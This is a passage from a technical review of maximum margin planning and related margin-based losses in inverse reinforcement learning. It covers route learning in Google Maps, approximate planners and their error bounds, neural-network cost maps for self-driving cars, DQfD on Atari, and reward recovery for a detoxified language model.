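Richer costs helped more than changing the training method. Per-segment costs raised the accuracy of maximum margin planning on car routes by 6.1 points and narrowed its gap behind maximum entropy from 2.8 points to 0.7. Part of the gain probably comes from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, a useful road was marked as private because of a gate that never closes, and a per-segment model learned to favour the road anyway.

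The remaining deficit of 0.7 points is unlikely to be chance. The validation set for these areas held 360,000 samples, and a difference a third as large, 0.23 points between receding horizon planning and maximum entropy, had a p-value of 0.051. Receding horizon planning, the paper's own method, therefore has only a marginal lead over maximum entropy in accuracy. Its clearer advantage is speed, since with ten random steps it trained 70% faster and still had the highest accuracy.

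The trips came from people who were using the app for navigation, so some drivers may have followed its suggestions. If so, an exact match partly measures agreement with the existing route planner. All the methods were tested on the same trips, but the scores may be a weaker measure of what drivers would choose unaided.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* attributes the weakness of maximum margin planning to a lack of robustness to real-world noise. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the taxi results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The researchers never set the margin to zero or compared different loss fields, so it is unclear whether the loss term helped or hurt. They also trained only their own method on the global network, where it matched 49.6% of car routes, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs.

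Slack variables let maximum margin planning learn from imperfect experts, an advantage that Gammelli and colleagues still stress in their 2026 textbook. But the probabilistic methods did better than maximum margin planning on the routes of taxi drivers and app users, who are also imperfect experts.

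## What changes when the planner is approximate or the cost is a neural network?

The guarantees for maximum margin planning assume that the planner always finds the lowest-cost path on the loss-augmented map and costs are linear in the features. Many robots meet neither condition. A self-driving car can't compare every trajectory its steering allows while traffic moves around it, and its costs often come from a neural network that processes laser or camera data.

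### When the planner misses the worst path

A planner that fails to find the lowest-cost path on the augmented map understates the hinge loss. On the toy map with weights of 1 for road and 2 for mud, the augmented costs are 4 for the expert's path, 3 for path B through the mud and 2 for path C, the longer road. If the planner misses path C, it returns path B, and the program computes a violation of 1 instead of 2. The program also lowers the road weight, which path C would have raised. If the planner misses both paths, training stops on that map even though the margins are still unmet. Even Dijkstra's algorithm, which is exact on the real cost map, can miss the lowest-cost path when subtracting the loss makes some costs negative.

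In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues worked out how much such errors matter. They assumed a search with competitive ratio η, meaning that the option it finds scores at least η times the best score. Let a path's score be the size of its violation, so that the best score is the hinge loss h(w). If g is the usual difference in feature totals, Fᵢ(μᵢ − μ), for the path found, then

h(w′) ≥ h(w) + gᵀ(w′ − w) − (1 − η)h(w) for every w′.

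Such a g is a (1 − η)-subgradient. The violation of the path found is linear in w with slope g, so moving from w to w′ changes it by gᵀ(w′ − w). At w′ this violation is at most h(w′), and at w it is at least ηh(w). The change is therefore at most h(w′) − ηh(w), which rearranges to the inequality.

In the example, η is 0.5 and g = (3, −2). At the optimal weights (5/3, 3.5) the hinge loss is 0, but an exact subgradient would require it to be at least 2 − 1 = 1. The error term lowers this bound by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the inequality holds with equality.

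For a learner that follows γ-subgradients online, Ratliff and colleagues bound the average task loss over n maps by

1/(1 − γ) × [average hinge loss of w* + ‖w*‖√((1 + ln n)/n)].

With γ = 1 − η, the factor in front is 1/η. A planner that always finds a path whose violation is at least 80% of the worst one therefore raises the bound by 25%. If some weights satisfy every margin constraint, the bound still falls to zero as n grows.

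Ratliff and colleagues warn that approximate search does not quite supply the kind of subgradient this bound needs, probably because a planner's guarantee usually applies to the total cost of the path, not the size of the violation. For example, if a planner is guaranteed to return a path within 10% of the lowest cost, the lowest augmented cost is 100, and the expert's path costs 105, the planner may return a path that costs 110 and miss the violation. This gets more likely as training shrinks the violations.

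### Spending less time on each search

Measuring the planner's error as an amount instead of a ratio avoids this problem. If the path found costs at most ε more than the lowest-cost path on the augmented map, the computed hinge loss is too low by at most ε. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues prove that the usual feature difference is then an ε-subgradient, which means it satisfies the definition of a subgradient to within ε.

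The training algorithm, stochastic approximate mirror descent, picks one demonstration at random in each round, searches approximately for the worst violation, and updates the weights. Mirror descent generalises the subgradient step by measuring distances between weights in a way that suits the problem. One version multiplies each weight by an exponential factor instead of adding to it, so positive weights stay positive. This helps with planners such as A* that need positive costs.

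With step sizes c/√t, the average of the weights over T rounds has an expected objective within

(R²/c + cG²)/√T + (1/T) Σₜ εₜ

of the minimum, where R² limits the distance between any two allowed weight vectors, G limits the size of the subgradients, and εₜ is the search error in round t. A planner that is always within 0.1 of the lowest cost therefore adds at most 0.1 to the final gap. If the errors shrink in proportion to 1/t, the usual convergence rate returns. A designer can use a quick, rough planner at first and give it more time later.

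Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues tested the algorithm on 50 training decisions from simulated experts, each made up of 20 yes-or-no choices under 15 constraints. They compared all eight combinations of ordinary or mirror steps, one demonstration or all of them, and exact or approximate searches. For the approximate searches, they stopped a commercial solver after 0.03 seconds and used the best answer it had found. Each of the three changes made training faster, and using all three together was fastest. But a time limit doesn't guarantee any particular ε, so the theorem doesn't bound how far these runs could end up from the optimum.

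### Searching too few paths or too many

An approximate search can also cover the wrong set of outputs. *Training Structural SVMs when Exact Inference is Intractable* (Finley and Joachims, 2008) distinguishes undergenerating searches, which cover only some of the possible outputs, from overgenerating ones, which cover all of them plus some impossible ones.

An overgenerating search considers every real output and some extra ones, so cutting-plane training still ends with weights that meet every real constraint to within the tolerance. The average slack also remains an upper bound on the training loss if the program uses the same search to make predictions. But the extra outputs add constraints that can move the weights away from the true optimum. With an undergenerating search, training may end with weights that violate constraints the search never found. Finley and Joachims bound how far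 the result can be from the optimum when the search has a known competitive ratio.

In their experiments, a model chose which labels applied to an item, such as both "Iraq" and "oil" for a news article. The model had a weight for every pair of labels, which makes exact search intractable in general. But the datasets had only 6 to 14 labels, so the researchers could also check every combination. The undergenerating methods included a greedy search, which changed one label at a time, and loopy belief propagation, which repeatedly updated the estimate for each label using the estimates for the others. The overgenerating method was a linear program that could set a label to one half instead of 0 or 1.

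The table gives the percentage of wrong labels on test data when training and prediction used the same search.

| Data | Greedy | Belief propagation | Better of those two | Exact | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 10.7 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| Yeast | 21.6 | 24.3 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| Reuters | 5.3 | 15.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Mediamill | 23.4 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
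| Artificial, 6 labels | 8.9 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| Artificial, 10 labels | 7.3 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

Belief propagation sometimes got stuck on very poor answers, so it missed violated constraints and training ended early. On Reuters and the 10-label artificial data, the trained model did no better than giving every item the same labels. The relaxation did about as well as exact search.

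The relaxation often predicted poorly with models trained using a different search method, although it did well on some datasets. On the yeast data, a model trained with exact search got 45.9% of labels wrong when it predicted with the relaxation, and 84% of the labels were left undecided. After training with the relaxation, only 0.4% were undecided. An undecided, half-on label always incurs some loss, so training with the relaxation discourages such answers.

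Finley and Joachims also degraded the exact search on purpose, so that it returned answers with about 90% of the best score. Test errors changed little on the four real datasets, but on the six-label artificial data they rose from 6.9% to 13.2%. At lower quality, the error rates were erratic. On Mediamill, the error rate was 30.0% with answers at 70% of the best score, but 20.3% at 60%.

None of these datasets involves routes, but planners can make both kinds of error. A planner that samples a few trajectories or stops at a time limit undergenerates. One that ignores the robot's turning circle overgenerates, because it considers some paths the robot can't drive. Ignoring the turning circle is the safer error in training. The robot needs another planner when it drives, but if that planner is exact, its path was among the candidates in training and has a cost no higher than the expert's. The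 hinge loss therefore still bounds that path's task loss.

### Passing the subgradient through a network

Suppose a neural network with parameters θ computes the cost c_θ(x) of each cell x. The planner needs only the finished cost map, so loss-augmented planning works as before. If the planner returns μᵢ*, the slope of the hinge loss with respect to the cost of cell x is μᵢ(x) − μᵢ*(x). This is 1 where only the expert goes, −1 where only the planner's path goes, and 0 where both or neither go. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the parameters is

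g = Σₓ [μᵢ(x) − μᵢ*(x)] ∇_θ c_θ(x),

which ordinary backpropagation computes. With linear costs, ∇_θ c_θ(x) is the cell's feature vector and the formula reduces to Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*). Ratliff and colleagues noted in 2007 that their method extends the gradient training that Yann LeCun and others had used for networks with graph-structured outputs in 1998.

The hinge loss is still convex in the cost map, but no longer in the network's parameters. Suppose road on the toy map costs 5/3 and a tiny network computes the cost of mud as the product of two parameters, a and b. The hinge loss is then 7 − 2ab, or zero if that is negative. The parameters (1, 3.5) and (−1, −3.5) both give a loss of zero, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 7. A convex function cannot rise between two minima. The slope at (0, 0) is also zero, so gradient-based training that starts there never changes the parameters.

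The results on convergence, regret and new maps rely on convexity, so they no longer apply when the cost is a neural network. The bound on the task loss still holds, because it depends only on the cost map and the planner. More flexible costs don't always improve accuracy. In the Google Maps study, adding a network to the per-segment costs made maximum margin planning less accurate on car routes, although it helped the other two methods.

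### The worst of a sample of trajectories

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) trains a self-driving car's planner with a loss of this kind. The network takes laser scans and a detailed road map as input. It locates other vehicles, forecasts their movements, and produces a cost map for every half second of the next three seconds. A trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs at the places it reaches at those times.

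Because the car must obey physical limits on steering and acceleration, finding the lowest-cost trajectory exactly is NP-hard. The planner instead samples straight lines, circular arcs and curves that tighten or loosen steadily, each at constant acceleration, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Training also uses samples. For one demonstration, the loss is

max over samples i of Σₜ max(0, ĉᵗ − cᵢᵗ + dᵢᵗ + γᵢᵗ),

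where ĉᵗ is the cost of the expert's position at time t and cᵢᵗ that of sample i. The required lead has two parts. The distance between the two positions is dᵢᵗ, and γᵢᵗ is a constant that applies only when the sample breaks a traffic rule, for example by hitting a vehicle or running a red light.

This keeps the main idea of maximum margin planning, although Zeng and colleagues don't cite the 2006 paper. The required lead grows with how bad the alternative is, and each update corrects for the one with the largest loss. But sampled trajectories replace the planner's search, and the lead is checked separately at each time step. Suppose the expert's positions cost 2 at both of two steps, a sample's cost 10 and 1, and the required lead is 1 per step. Over the whole trajectory, the expert leads by 7 and needs only 2. But at the second step the sample costs 1 less than the expert instead of 1 more,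 so the loss is 2. Zeng and colleagues chose this version to keep any one time step from dominating.

Sampling also invalidates the bound on the task loss. On the road, the car's candidates normally don't include the exact trajectory an expert would drive, so the one it picks may have a higher cost than the expert's. In training, the search is undergenerating because it covers only a sample of the possible trajectories, and overgenerating because each sample has a 0.8 probability of ignoring the car's actual starting state, such as its speed. Zeng and colleagues included the samples that ignore this state to give the network easier examples to start with.

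Zeng and colleagues tested the traffic term by removing only that term from the system. Without it, 1.40% of planned trajectories led to a collision within three seconds, compared with 0.78% with it. Traffic violations rose only from 2.99% to 3.26%. The collision rate was 2.21% for a hand-designed cost map with the same sampler and 1.72% for a network that copied the driver's trajectory directly. The results support including safety in the margin, but they did not test the system without the distance term or without any margin.

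### Which margin prevents collisions?

Later driving planners kept margins that combine distance and safety. *QuAD* (2024) adds a collision term to the distance between waypoints. It first trains a network to predict which space other road users will occupy, then freezes the network and trains only the weights that combine the resulting costs. If the total cost is a weighted sum, this last stage is again a convex problem.

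*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) tested the components of the margin more thoroughly. Its network estimates costs for 512 sampled trajectories that the car could drive. The required margin grows with a sample's distance from the expert's trajectory and jumps if the sample collides or leaves the road. The loss averages the 32 largest violations instead of only the worst, so each update corrects for many trajectories at once. But the average can be smaller than the worst violation, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the task loss, even for the sampled trajectories.

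The researchers replaced this loss with others and kept the network, the sampler and the rest of the training the same. They tested each version on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and on about 2.6 hours of driving in Germany without further training.

| Loss | Collisions on nuScenes, % | Distance from the driver on nuScenes, m | Collisions in Germany, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.71 |
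| Collisions and leaving the road only | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Adapted from Zeng and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Adapted from ST-P3, an earlier camera-based planner | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Only the margin changes across the first three rows, so they are good evidence that the choice of loss matters in planning. Using the safety terms alone separated the costs of safe and unsafe trajectories most widely, but it led to more collisions than using both sets of terms. The comparison with the older losses is harder to interpret. Abouelazm and colleagues say those losses mainly rank trajectories by distance from the expert, but Zeng and colleagues' original loss also penalises traffic violations.

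The collision rates are small, and the tests compared plans with recorded traffic, which could not react to the car. The researchers also did not test a fixed margin or no margin, so their results show which growing margin worked best but not how much a growing margin helps.

### A fixed margin on single actions

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, applied the margin to one action at a time. Their program, DQfD, learns Atari games from a few games played by a person and then from its own practice. It estimates Q(s, a), the future reward for taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. Since Q measures reward, the formula adds the margin instead of subtracting it. In a state where the person chose action a_E, the loss is

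max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where l is 0 for a_E and 0.8 for every other action.

This has the form of the structured hinge loss, but the output is a single action, so finding the worst violation only requires comparing at most 18 actions, not running a planner. The Q-value of every wrong action must be at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrated action, however bad the mistake. The program also learns values instead of costs, because the game provides the rewards. Those rewards fix the scale of Q, so the size of the margin matters. The program takes logarithms of the scores, so one point becomes a reward of about 0.69, slightly less than the margin.

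The margin alone would not relate the value of one state to the value of the next. The compact quadratic program does this with Bellman constraints, whereas DQfD adds ordinary Q-learning losses, which penalise inconsistent values. The demonstrations don't show the results of actions the person never took, so the network's estimates for those actions are arbitrary. Without the margin, Q-learning would spread the highest of these estimates to other states. The margin pushes them below the value of the person's action.

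DQfD applies the margin loss only to the demonstrations, so the program can still find better moves through its own play. It outscored the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also applies this loss only to expert demonstrations when training its player.

When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss from DQfD on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the program started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. They also tried replacing the margin with cross-entropy, a standard probabilistic loss for classification. This version did worse than DQfD on both games but much better than two methods with no loss for copying the person's actions. Copying the person clearly helped, but two games are weak evidence that a margin is the best way to do it. They did not report results for other margin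 sizes.

### Fixed margins for language models

Max-margin reward learning for language models can also use fixed margins. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward that a language model had learned from being trained to avoid toxic text. They paired its outputs with those of the original model and looked for a reward, linear in a numerical representation of the text, that ranks the trained model's output higher. If Δ is the reward of the trained model's output minus that of the original's, the loss for a pair is max(0, M − Δ), with the same margin M for every pair. For pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties, the method adds a second loss with a larger constant.

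That larger margin depends on how badly the learner is doing on a pair, not on how bad the rejected text is, so a mildly rude answer and a violently abusive one can require the same margin. A loss-scaled margin would be larger for the abusive answer.

| Method | The expert's choice must beat | Required lead | Search for the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | Every path | Grows with the task loss | Planner |
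| Zeng and colleagues | Sampled trajectories | Distance, plus a constant for traffic violations | Worst sample |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Sampled trajectories | Grows with distance, jumps for collisions or leaving the road | 32 worst samples |
| Hester and colleagues | Other single actions | 0.8 | Check every action |
| Patel and colleagues | One given output | M, or a larger constant for difficult pairs | None |

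Patel and colleagues report that the larger margin improved the recovered rewards in their detoxification tests. They also prove that it shrinks the set of rewards consistent with the data, and conclude that it makes the reward less ambiguous. The proof is correct, but the reduction in ambiguity is limited, because any reward that ranks a pair correctly, however narrowly, can be multiplied by a large enough constant to meet any fixed margin. The larger margin therefore rules out exact ties and rewards that are too small, but keeps every strict ranking that the data already allowed.
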